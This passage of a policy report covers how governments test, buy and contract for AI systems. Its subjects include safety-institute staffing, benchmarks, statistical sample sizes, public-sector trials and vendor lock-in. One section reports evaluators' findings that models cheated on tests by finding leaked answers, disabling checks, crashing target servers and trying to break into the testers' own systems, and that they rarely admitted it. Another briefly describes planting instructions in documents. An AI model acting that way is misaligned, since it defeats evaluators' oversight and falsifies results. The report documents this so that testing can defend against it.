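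His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also been CAISSI's acting director. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, ABC News reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

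Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The second view has some merit. Transformer found that CAISSI appeared to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it, yet had little influence on the decision. Better access to decision-makers could make CAISSI's work more useful, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether politics has affected the results while CAISSI isn't publishing them.

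AISI's leadership has also changed, though less abruptly. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had come from the intelligence agency GCHQ. By the end of November AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

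### Testing a former employer

Many of the people who know most about frontier models learned what they know at the companies that make them. Leung once led the governance team at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at CAISI, led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

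People also move from government institutes to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

These evaluators can be worth the risk. IFP points out that developers keep much of what they know about their models secret from competitors, so a government may have no other way to learn how training runs work or where problems tend to go unnoticed. A former insider also knows which documents exist and which questions a company will find awkward.

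An evaluator may go easy on a former employer or a possible future one. Shares are the simplest conflict of interest to deal with, because the government can require new staff to sell them. It can also bar staff from testing their former company's systems for a year or two. Neither rule does much to stop evaluators from favouring a possible future employer, and anyone on a 24-month appointment has to think about their next job. A waiting period before joining a developer would help, but it would put off some of the best candidates unless the government paid them during it.

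Other regulators accept similar conflicts. Twelve of the secondments on the Civil Service Commission's 2025 list took lawyers from private firms to Britain's competition authority for five to eight months, under a scheme for recruiting experts in competition and consumer law. Some of those firms presumably represent companies that the authority may investigate. The authority can exclude a secondee from a particular case, but an AI evaluator who can't work on two companies is much less useful, because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

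Burns had given up his shares, the usual remedy for a financial conflict, but the reported objection was to his association with a company that the White House was fighting. Ethics rules can't protect an official from that kind of objection. The next candidate for the post will have to consider giving up a very large sum for a job that could end within a week.

### Buying the evaluation

A state that can't hire enough evaluators can pay outsiders to do some of the work. IFP's budget for CAISSI sets aside about 10% for contracts and grants, and IFP thinks outside researchers could do much of the work on hard problems such as finding backdoors in a model.

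CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI, an American company that builds training data and tests for AI, produced a chemistry test called DualChem in October 2026. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and how to synthesise substances, which could have harmless or harmful uses. Experts selected the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

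Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models often identified that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers did not find more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected to.

CAISSI and Scale worked on DualChem under a cooperative research agreement, which lets a US government laboratory contribute staff and facilities but not pay its partner, so strictly speaking CAISSI didn't buy the test. Scale supplied the skill and capacity to build tests. The government chose chemistry as the subject and supplied its knowledge of the risks and its ability to bring experts together. For a centre with $10 million a year, this is an attractive way to get a test it could not easily have made alone.

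It also creates a different kind of conflict of interest. Scale sells data to AI developers, and Meta, which trains its own frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said Scale could build such tests "over and over again" in other fields, which would make the government a regular customer or partner.

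In 2025, the EU's AI Office issued an ordinary tender, worth about €9 million, for technical help with assessing general-purpose models. It divided the work into lots, including chemical and biological threats, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This lets it choose a biology specialist for one lot and a cybersecurity company for another, instead of relying on a single contractor for everything. But its own staff then have to compare results from several teams that use different methods.

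The Army's Project Linchpin also has a testing contract, but the project prepares AI for the Army's own use, so the work is closer to acceptance testing. A contractor that is good at acceptance testing may know nothing about nerve agents.

### Checking the contractor's work

A government that contracts out evaluation still needs people who can tell a good test from a bad one. DualChem is an example of what they would have to do.

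They would start by working out what the score means. Scale wanted to study uplift, which is how much a model helps a novice, but a score on 600 questions measures what the model knows, which is related but not the same. The best model got a third of the answers wrong, and those errors might cause a novice to fail. A novice might also do just as well with a textbook. To measure uplift, evaluators would have to compare novices who have the model with novices who don't, on a task that is safe to try.

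A statistician would add that the 67% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, if the 600 questions are like a random sample of all the questions Scale could have asked. An official should therefore hesitate before telling a minister that a model scoring 67% is more dangerous than one scoring 65%.

The government also needs chemists who can check the answers, though they don't have to check all of them. If 30 of the 600 official answers (5%) were wrong, a chemist who checked 60 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. At an hour a question, this would take less than two weeks, which even a very small institute could manage if it had a chemist.

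Checking whether a test measured the model's full ability is harder. IFP notes that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software and tools around it, so testers have to try several arrangements of these to find out what it can do. They also have to read long records of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, guessed, or failed because of a faulty question. If a contractor tries only one arrangement and reports a low score, an official without this experience may conclude that the model is safe.

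The state should therefore be able to run the test itself, with its own copy of the questions, its own computing power and engineers who understand the scoring software. It doesn't need to reproduce every result. But developers now release new models every few weeks, and if only the contractor can run the test, the state will have to go back each time and wait behind other customers, who may include the developers.

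## Testing a system before a public body uses it

An agency can do most of its acceptance testing with experienced caseworkers, a statistician and someone who can write simple software.

Suppose a benefits agency wants a tool that summarises medical evidence for caseworkers who decide disability claims. The acceptance test would have eight steps whether the agency built the tool or bought it, though some steps are easier for a builder and others for a buyer.

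| Step | Easier for a builder | Easier for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task and the harm from errors | Redesign the tool to avoid the riskiest part of the task | Reject the product and try another |
| Measure how staff do now | Take measurements while watching staff to design the tool | Ask how staff at the vendor's other customers perform |
| Build a hidden test set | Run it on government computers, if the model is open-weight | Keep it from the developers, who work elsewhere |
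| Score the results blind | Trace an error to the scan reader, the search or the model | Compare rival products without having a stake in any of them |
| Check results for different groups | Change the tool if it serves one group badly | Ask for results from customers who serve more people from a small group |
| Attack the system | Attack each component separately and read its instructions | Benefit from flaws that other customers find |
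| Run a small trial | Log every action and choose who gets each feature | Start quickly with a finished product |
| Retest after every model update | Keep the old model until the new one passes, unless its supplier withdraws it first | Share test results with other customers |

A buyer may need a contractual right to test before it can do much of this at all.

### Deciding what counts as a good result

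The testers start by writing down what a good summary contains and the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a summary leaves out a diagnosis, the agency might wrongly refuse someone a benefit. If it includes an irrelevant appointment, the caseworker loses a minute. Both mistakes count equally in a single accuracy figure, so the agency should set a separate limit for each. It should set these limits before seeing any results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever score the tool gets.

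An agency has no ready-made test to run on an AI system before using it. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet because AI services vary so much.

The Defense Department first funded Maven, a program that picks out possible military targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities quickly. Officials then found that without such requirements they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they later added performance measures to the contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts and tested their systems before committing to larger purchases. A team that has spent a year building its own tool can't easily do the same.

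Next, the agency measures how well caseworkers do without the tool. It asks several of them to summarise the same files, times them, and has medical experts count the missing diagnoses. A tool that finds 90% of the diagnoses could be a big improvement if caseworkers find 80%, but it would be worse than caseworkers who find 98%. At least two experts should check some of the same files, because they will sometimes disagree about what a summary should include, and no tool can agree perfectly with both.

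### A test set that the vendor has never seen

OMB tells agencies to run independent evaluations on data that the vendor can't access and that resembles what the system will handle in use. For the benefits agency, this means a random sample of recent claim files, including the crooked scans and the handwritten letters. Experts read each file and list the diagnoses before anybody runs the tool. The testers can add rare or difficult cases, but they should report those results separately, since including them would distort the overall accuracy figure.

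A vendor's own test data may be too similar to the system's training data to show how well the system works on other data. The US disaster agency FEMA bought a system that assessed damage to buildings from aerial images. Officials found that it had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. A test on images from the original regions could easily have missed any such drop in accuracy.

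When an agency tests a product that runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor receives the test files, though not the experts' answers. To protect the test set, the agency can hold back part of it for later tests and forbid the vendor to keep or train on the files it receives. If the tool is built in-house, its developers may adjust it until it does well on the test files, so someone outside the team should hold the test set.

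### How many test items are enough

A small test can give a misleading answer by chance. The standard 95% margin of error for an accuracy score is:

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of items)

If the tool gets 90% of 400 items right, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400), or about 3 percentage points. Its true accuracy is therefore probably between 87% and 93%, provided the 400 items are a random sample of the files it will process.

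In a February 2026 publication summarised in its *New Report*, NIST separates "benchmark accuracy", or performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", or performance on all the similar questions testers could have asked. A public body nearly always wants to know the generalized accuracy. NIST analysed results from 22 frontier models on three well-known tests and noted that two models can differ reliably on a fixed set without differing reliably on the wider population of questions. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its product beat a rival on a public test without giving a buyer good reason to expect better summaries of next month's claims.

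Comparing two versions of a tool takes many more items than measuring one. Suppose the agency wants to notice if an update lowers accuracy from 90% to 87%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning that if accuracy really has fallen that far, the test will detect it four times out of five. If each version answers a separate set of items, the number needed per version is:

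items = 7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,770

The 7.85 comes from the chosen false-alarm rate and statistical power. With 400 items per version, the agency could reliably detect only a fall of about 7 points or more.

The agency can save a great deal of work by giving both versions the same items. Only the items on which one version is right and the other wrong then affect the comparison. If 5% of items get worse after the update and 2% get better, accuracy falls by 3 points, and the number needed is:

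items = 7.85 × (0.05 + 0.02) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 610

At ten minutes an answer, scoring 610 new answers takes about 100 hours, and scoring 1,770 takes nearly 300. However, the agency can't know in advance how many items will change. If 8% got worse and 5% got better, accuracy would still fall by 3 points, but the test would need about 1,130 items.

Rare failures are even harder to test for. If the tool never misses a life-threatening condition in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a tool with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). In an agency that handles 100,000 claims a year, 1% is 1,000 people. Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a failure gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 such trials. Few agencies can score that many by hand. For the most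 serious errors, they will also need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the tool, such as a caseworker who checks the diagnoses against the original letters.

### Scoring blind, and the evaluation of Consult

The people who score the summaries shouldn't know whether a caseworker or the tool wrote them, or which version of the tool. They should also work from the experts' list of diagnoses instead of correcting the tool's summary, because people tend to accept an answer already in front of them.

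The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) is a large and unusually open test of an in-house tool, but the scoring was not blind. Consult sorts replies to public consultations by theme. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had to decide whether to use it for a consultation on reforming disability benefits, so 125 reviewers checked how Consult had sorted 87,738 replies to 17 questions. Consult first proposed themes for each question, and officials could edit them. A language model then assigned one or more of the approved themes to each reply.

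The evaluators used the F1 score, which combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. A perfect match scores 1. If the reviewer marks themes A and C but Consult marks only A, the first share is 0.5 and the second is 1, so the F1 score is 2 ÷ (1/0.5 + 1/1), or about 0.67.

In the main phase, one reviewer checked each of 70,738 replies. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of them, and the average F1 score was 0.816. In an earlier phase, two reviewers each checked the same 17,000 replies and gave identical themes for 65% of them. Their F1 score against each other was 0.710. The unit concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process, because its themes matched the reviewers' themes more closely than the reviewers' themes matched one another.

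The design can't support that conclusion, because every reviewer began with Consult's themes on the screen and changed them only where necessary. A reviewer in a hurry would leave the themes alone, which would raise Consult's score, and reviewers spent 19 seconds or less on half of the replies.

Starting everyone from Consult's answer also means that reviewers will tend to agree with Consult more than with each other, even if its themes are mediocre. If two reviewers each independently change Consult's answer on 27% of the replies, each agrees with Consult on 73%. But both leave the answer unchanged on only 53% (0.73 × 0.73), and on the rest they agree only when they happen to make the same change. Officials also gave feedback on the themes between the two phases, so the scores may be based on different lists of themes.

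The replies from a campaign website show how much a test's set-up matters. When two reviewers checked each reply, Consult's F1 scores against them were about 0.42 and 0.46, slightly below the reviewers' 0.48 against each other. In the single-review phase, Consult's score was about 0.86. The evaluation doesn't explain this rise, which the unit took as an encouraging improvement. A score that nearly doubles within one evaluation more likely reflects a change in the themes or in how people reviewed them than a much better tool.

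Other parts of the study are more useful. Officials mostly want to know which concerns came up most often, so the evaluators compared the ranking of themes before and after the reviewers' changes. Common themes moved by half a place on average, and only 4 of 140 moved by more than two places. Reviewers added nearly three times as many themes as they removed, which suggests that Consult's usual mistake is to miss a point. Because the test started before the consultation closed, the unit also checked 3,400 replies afterwards, in case late ones were different. This check gave an F1 score of 0.849.

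A small blind test would have settled much of the doubt. Some reviewers could have sorted 600 replies into themes from scratch, and others could have judged both sets of themes without knowing which came from Consult. Six hundred replies is less than 1% of the number that people reviewed anyway. Because the same unit built and evaluated Consult, the blind test would also have made the result more convincing to outsiders.

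### Checking results for different groups

A tool can be accurate on average and still do badly for some people. The medical summariser might work well on typed English letters and poorly on translated ones, which would put recent immigrants at a disadvantage.

The Consult evaluators checked for this by comparing replies from people who said they had a disability or health condition with replies from people who said they did not. Reviewers changed Consult's themes for 27.0% of replies from disabled people and 27.6% of replies from others, and the F1 scores were almost the same. Consult could still have sorted replies correctly into a list of themes that left out disabled people's concerns, so the evaluators also compared how often reviewers chose "none of the above". They did so for 4.41% of replies from disabled people and 4.39% of replies from others. The rate was higher, at 5.80%, for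 people who preferred not to answer the disability question, but the evaluators judged the difference too small to matter in practice.

Consult had tens of thousands of replies to work with, but the benefits agency has only 400 test files. If 40 of those contain translated letters and the system is right on 90% of them, the margin of error for that group is about 9 points, so the test could miss a serious problem. The agency should collect more files from the groups it is most worried about. To measure each group's accuracy to within 3 points, it needs about 400 files from each.

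When a public body that built its own tool finds that translated letters cause errors, it can change how the tool reads them or send those letters to a person. A body that bought the tool can also send the letters to a person, but it usually has to ask the vendor to change how the tool reads them.

### Attacking the system

Some people will try to misuse the tool. A claimant could hide a sentence in a letter that instructs the model to describe the condition as severe. A member of staff could try to extract a neighbour's medical history. Testers should plant such sentences in realistic files, and log in with limited permissions to see whether they can get information they shouldn't. They should also try ordinary bad input, such as an empty file or two people's records scanned together, which will be far more common than attacks.

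Singapore's GovTech offers part of this work as a shared service for government teams. Its Litmus product tests AI applications for safety and security weaknesses, so each agency doesn't have to write its own attacks. GovTech's engineers also built RabakBench, a set of harmful and harmless messages in Singlish (the local form of English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and found that many widely used safety filters did markedly worse on these messages. A government is well placed to make test material like this, because a foreign vendor may never have tested its product on Singlish.

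A best practice document published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement whose guidance Singapore's AI safety institute hosts, is less help with this step because it excludes red-teaming and doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. It can help a tester run an existing benchmark properly, but an agency with an unusual task also has to do the parts it leaves out.

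### Trying it with real staff

A tool that does well in tests on stored files can still fail in the office. Caseworkers may ignore it, or trust it so much that they stop reading the letters. In a small trial, the agency can give some caseworkers closed files with a mistake left in the summary and count how many notice. It should also choose at random who gets the tool first, and compare how long cases take and how many decisions are wrong with and without it.

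Britain's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a bought assistant, mostly measured something easier, the time it saved users. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers 3,549 head-office staff who had licences between October 2024 and March 2025. It draws on surveys of these staff and a comparison group without licences, and on interviews with 19 users. After adjusting for differences in jobs, grades, and enthusiasm for AI, it estimates that Copilot saved its users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

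This trial was better designed than some earlier government trials, which had no comparison group, and the evaluators were frank about its weaknesses. Users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, so they may have been keener on technology in ways the adjustments didn't capture. Nobody measured how long tasks took before the trial. Every result was self-reported, including the finding that 73% of users thought their work had improved. Only 48% of licence holders answered the survey, and if the others saved no time, the average saving would be about 9 minutes a day.

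Other British trials suggest that a trial's design affects its result. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* ran in the last three months of 2024 and had no comparison group. Its 20,000 participants reported saving 26 minutes a day. HMRC, the tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. After adjusting staff reports for bias, HMRC estimated a saving of 2–3% of the working week, or roughly 9 to 13 minutes a day. Stronger designs produced smaller estimates, although differences between the departments' work could explain some of this.

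The Department for Business and Trade's trial of Copilot with 1,000 staff found small time savings on most tasks, particularly writing, but some tasks took longer. It found no evidence that the savings had improved productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025).

These surveys would be a poor basis for the benefits agency's decision. Its case system probably already records when a caseworker opens and closes a claim, and experts can check a sample of the decisions. Those records would show whether a caseworker who saved ten minutes on reading then spent eight of them correcting the summary. If a builder designs the tool to log edits, it can also see which parts of a summary caseworkers rewrite.

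### Retesting when the model changes

A vendor can replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name or telling its customers. The new model may be better on average but worse at reading handwriting. A tool's accuracy can also drop even if the model stays the same, for example when hospitals start using a new form. An agency that tested only before launch will learn about either problem from complaints.

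The agency should therefore keep its test set, the old answers and the scores. After an announced update, it runs the new version on the same items and compares the two versions using the paired calculation. To catch unannounced changes, it can run a few dozen fixed files every week and check the answers for unusual differences. Before doing this, it needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed, since most language models don't give identical answers every time.

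In NIST's statistical work, the tested models scored about 83% on average on two tasks, one with simple tables and one with logical arguments. On the table task, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On the logic task, their answers to the same question varied more. If an agency's tool shows the first pattern, the agency should find out which kinds of file it tends to get wrong. If the tool shows the second, running it twice on each file and flagging any disagreement might catch many of the errors.

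Before adding a model to USAi, its shared platform, GSA checks it for unsafe output such as hate speech, tests how well it answers questions and has red-teamers attack it, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). Users can see which models have the highest and lowest bias scores. Officials told GAO that they run the same performance tests on the leading models over time, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

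Agencies can also compare models themselves. USAi's *Chat* page describes a tool that sends one prompt to several models, and USAi's *Console* gives agencies access to the platform team's tests. The chat tool is a quick way to rule out a poor model, but an official who picks a favourite after five prompts has little evidence for the choice, because a model that handles all five correctly could still fail more than 40% of the time.

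USAi could spread good testing practice widely. MeriTalk reported in June 2026 that more than 25 agencies were using it and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. CAISI, which also tests frontier models, agreed in March 2026 to help GSA develop methods for testing models in agencies' real work, before and after deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

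By design, GSA can't see how other agencies' staff use the platform. This protects their data, but GSA won't notice if a model update causes the same mistake in ten agencies unless those agencies report it. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said the agency would publish the platform's first six months of results, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). The most useful results for other buyers would be the scores of successive versions of the same model, with the number of test items behind them.

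### Models that cheat on tests

Governments increasingly want AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software instead of only writing text. Agents are harder to test because they can sometimes get a high score without doing the task.

Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of CAISI searched the centre's old test records for cases of models cheating, and they describe two kinds. In "solution contamination", the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, for example by looking up a published walkthrough of a hacking exercise. In "grader gaming", it exploits a weakness in the scoring, for example by disabling the checks its code is supposed to pass.

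Successful cheating was rare on two of the public benchmarks examined, where each type found appeared in 0.3% of logs or less. On an internal cybersecurity test the rate was 4.8%, because models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. These are minimum figures, and even a rate of 4.8% is larger than the 3-point change in accuracy that the benefits agency would need hundreds of items to detect. Cheating could therefore hide a real decline or create an apparent improvement.

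In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AISI reported attempts at cheating in every model it checked for it. A separate AI model read the records of cybersecurity tests and flagged actions that broke the rules. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. One test was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model being tested kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

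Asking a model about cheating is not a reliable check. When AISI asked, models said their cheating was wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI's staff therefore read the records by hand before publishing any capability results.

These tests involved hacking and programming, and the rates may be quite different for office work. But an AI agent in government could fail in a similar way. If the benefits agency told an agent to clear a queue of incomplete claims and scored it on how many it cleared, the agent might mark claims as complete without the missing documents. Testers should check the case files to see what changed rather than rely on the agent's report. They should also include a few tasks that can't be done, where the right response is to stop and say so.

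### NIST's tools for testers

NIST spent much of 2026 on methods that agencies could use for these jobs. Its draft guide on automated benchmarks, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until March. In August it published a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests instead of using a general one. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as customisable for many kinds of system. NIST (2026) invited comments from procurement specialists as well as researchers, which was sensible because many agencies buy their AI.

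In July, NIST opened the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for grading models on exclusive data. An organisation supplies a dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests on its own isolated system, so the developers never receive the data. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty, according to its road map (NIST, 2026).

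NIST's service could help a small agency that may have excellent test files but lacks both the computers to run many models and a safe way to share the files with vendors. NIST eventually wants the service to cover hundreds of tasks and handle controlled government data, but it began with only three tests and results from one model. The first tasks all involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). NIST will accept very few new tests in the first phase.

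AITE also evaluates models, not the finished products agencies use. If the benefits agency supplied its claim files, it could learn which model reads medical letters best. The agency would still have to do its own tests of the scan reader, the search tool and how caseworkers use the summaries.

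## Writing the contract and keeping the ability to leave

An agency can test a system it has bought only if the vendor lets it, and a vendor has less reason to agree once the agency has signed. The contract can establish the agency's right to test and specify what it keeps if it changes supplier. Without such terms, the agency risks lock-in, where leaving a vendor costs so much that the agency stays even though it could get better terms elsewhere.

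### What a buyer needs in writing

The main American policy on AI contracts is OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It applies to contracts that agencies have put out to bid since 30 September 2025 and to older ones extended after that date. GAO treated it as current policy in April 2026. The memorandum lists the subjects a contract must cover but leaves the wording to each agency. GSA's AI clause of autumn 2026 is a newer attempt to supply standard wording.

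| Clause | What the buyer gains | What OMB tells agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before award | Evidence from its own work instead of the vendor's figures | Must test, as far as practicable |
| Testing after award | A way to notice that the system has got worse | Must secure this right, with enough access and time to use it |
| Notice of changes | A chance to retest before staff get a new version | Should consider requiring notice of new AI features |
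| Logs | The means to trace a bad answer | No specific term, though OMB encourages documentation for tracking performance |
| Data and outputs | Control of its records and freedom to share results | Must set out who owns what, and bar the vendor from training public or commercial models on non-public data without consent |
| Publishing results | Lets other buyers learn from its tests | Must keep the right to disclose results internally; no term on publication |
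| Incident reports | News of failures at other customers | No specific term |
| Help with moving out | Usable data and working knowledge after the contract ends | Must include protection against lock-in, such as portable data and knowledge transfer |

OMB is much firmer about testing than about changes to the model. It only encourages agencies to require that vendors meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one fails. An agency that leaves these terms out of its contract could have full testing rights and still first learn of a new model when its caseworkers complain.

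A stronger clause might require 30 days' notice of a new version and let the agency stay on the old one until the new one passes the agency's tests. The notice period has to be long enough to run those tests. If a benefits agency needs about 100 hours to score 610 answers, two people couldn't finish in a week.

The contract needs a separate clause on logs because the vendor holds them when it runs the system. The agency should ask for each request and answer, the documents the software retrieved, and the model version, all in a format it can read without the vendor's software. The contract should also require the vendor to report incidents, because a vendor with many customers may hear about a fault long before most of them notice it.

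The right to publish test results is the easiest right to overlook. Under OMB's rules, a vendor can't stop an agency from discussing results internally, but it could still insist that the agency not make them public. Other cities and departments would then have to repeat the same tests or rely on the vendor's advertising. An agency can ask for the right to publish its scores while keeping the test questions secret.

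The memorandum does not cover intelligence agencies or AI that forms part of a national security system. It also excludes common commercial products that contain AI but have substantial other purposes, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. Such products are one of the main ways agencies get AI without deliberately buying it. OMB thinks the rules probably do apply if staff use the word processor mainly for its AI, so an agency may have to reconsider whether a product is exempt as the vendor adds features.

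The European Union has voluntary model clauses for public buyers, with a full version for high-risk AI systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full version follows the structure of the EU's AI Act, so it covers record-keeping, technical documentation, human oversight and audits. It leaves out intellectual property, acceptance, payment and liability, which a buyer has to take from its ordinary contract. American officials could borrow the European wording on logs, and European officials could learn from how OMB handles the end of a contract.

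### What agencies lost without the right terms

GAO's review includes several contracts whose terms later caused problems. FEMA did not obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract for its building-damage system, so officials couldn't share the system's outputs with other federal and state bodies. Those bodies need to know where houses have been destroyed in a disaster, so the system was much less useful without the rights.

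The contract for FEMA's planning tool had a different gap. It gave officials no right to make the vendor test the tool after the award. FEMA has since retired both tools, but GAO does not connect the retirements to the contracts, so better terms might not have kept either one in use.

The officials in charge of Maven, the military targeting program, had more chances to correct their mistakes. They added the performance terms their early contracts lacked, and held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting officers to work out which data and intellectual property rights would let other companies compete for future work. Even afterwards, they told GAO they needed more training on these clauses. Maven is a large program with its own computer scientists, so a small agency will probably find the subject at least as hard.

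Price terms can be just as important. The Army wanted AI to improve targeting on the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle, and received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. GAO reports that the fees would have totalled more than $500 million a year.

The Army rejected the proposal and is looking for cheaper ways to license the software. It could refuse because it had not yet committed itself. If it had built the vehicles around one company's software before negotiating the fee, refusing would have meant removing a working system from every vehicle. A buyer should therefore agree a price for the whole fleet, office or caseload before it runs a pilot, even if it never buys at that scale.

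### Repairing a system from the outside

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a buyer can repair if it finds that a system treats some groups unfairly but its contract gives it only the system's outputs. The paper studies early warning systems, which colleges use to predict which students are at risk of dropping out, so that advisers can offer help. Colleges usually buy these systems, and the vendor decides what counts as success, which facts about a student the model uses and what data to train it on.

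The researchers used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. They built their own early warning system and then tried to repair it as a customer would, without opening or retraining the model. They tested six published methods. Five used the model's probability scores and labels for students' demographic groups, for example to change the score at which a student gets a warning flag. The sixth also used the college's own data to train a substitute model.

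None of this gave the college a reliable way to fix the unfairness. The methods moved it from one group to another without consistently reducing it, and small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. Two of the methods favoured groups that were already better off, because the versions tested used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose 80% of international students and 60% of domestic students finish their courses. A perfectly accurate system would predict success for 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. To predict success for equal shares of both groups, it would have to make some wrong predictions. A college therefore has to choose which kind of fairness it wants, whatever contract it signs.

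If an adviser has time for only 40 students, the college can add a student to a full list only by removing another. McConvey and colleagues give the example of an international student struggling in his third language. The model has learned that international students usually finish, so it gives him a good score and nobody contacts him. A manager's dashboard could show that the groups now have similar rates even though students like him are still missing from the list. The researchers call this "fairness theatre", though they don't think anyone intends to deceive.

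The study covers one college, and the researchers imitated the limits of a purchase instead of studying a vendor's actual product. They made all six repairs from outside the model, so the study can't show how much better a college would do with full access. Still, vendors provide outputs more consistently than anything else, so a buyer that plans to "adjust for bias later" has reason to doubt that it can. Before signing, it should ask which student data the model uses, how the vendor defines success and who is in the training data. It could also seek the right to have the vendor retrain the model if tests on the buyer's own records show a serious problem.

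### How an agency becomes locked in

Lock-in usually builds up through ordinary work, long after the purchase. A vendor may store an agency's documents in its own format, and exporting them can lose the labels, links and access permissions that made them useful. Search tools compare passages using lists of numbers that work only with the model that made them, so an agency that changes that model has to convert every document again.

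Instructions written for one model are also hard to move to another. Staff may spend months finding wording that makes one model produce a good summary, and another model may follow the same wording too literally or ignore parts of it. The agency owns the text of its instructions, but it has to repeat much of the work of getting them right when it changes models.

Staff also learn a particular model's weaknesses. Scientific American notes that every AI model fails in its own ways. An experienced user knows which answers to check twice, but that knowledge can be misleading with a new model. For a while after the change, staff may catch fewer errors even if the new model makes fewer.

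Replacing a model on a classified Pentagon system is slow because the new model must first pass strict security reviews, and staff have to remove the old one from each connected system separately. An expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". Civilian agencies have lighter rules, but a vendor that already has approval still has an advantage over one that must wait for it.

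When a vendor bundles a chatbot with an office suite that the agency needs anyway, dropping the chatbot saves nothing, so a rival product has to be worth its full price, not just the difference between the two prices. OMB suggests that agencies give credit to bidders who avoid such practices, including tied products, minimum spending and discounts that depend on using one vendor. GSA's 2026 agreement for Claude has no minimum purchase, which is consistent with this advice.

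Contracts can address some of these causes much better than others. A clause can require a standard export format, and OMB wants contracts to give agencies rights to any code and models a vendor produces for them. OMB also tells agencies to start arranging the transfer as soon as they decide not to extend a contract, and to agree on the data format and when access will end. No clause can transfer the staff's experience with a model, so an agency has to allow time for retraining.

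The best time to check an exit clause is during a pilot, while the vendor is still trying to win the agency's business. The agency can ask for a full export and give it to an engineer who has never used the product. If the engineer can't load the records into another system within a few days, the agency has learned at little expense that its clause is too weak.

### What one change of model costs

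Suppose a department runs 30 applications on one company's model, and the company withdraws it. Someone has to adjust each application's instructions, run its tests again and fix whatever has broken. If this takes 15 working days per application, the whole job takes:

30 applications × 15 days = 450 working days

A full-time employee works about 220 days a year, so one change of model uses about two years of staff time without adding any new features. If the company replaces its models once a year, the department needs two people permanently to maintain the features it already has.

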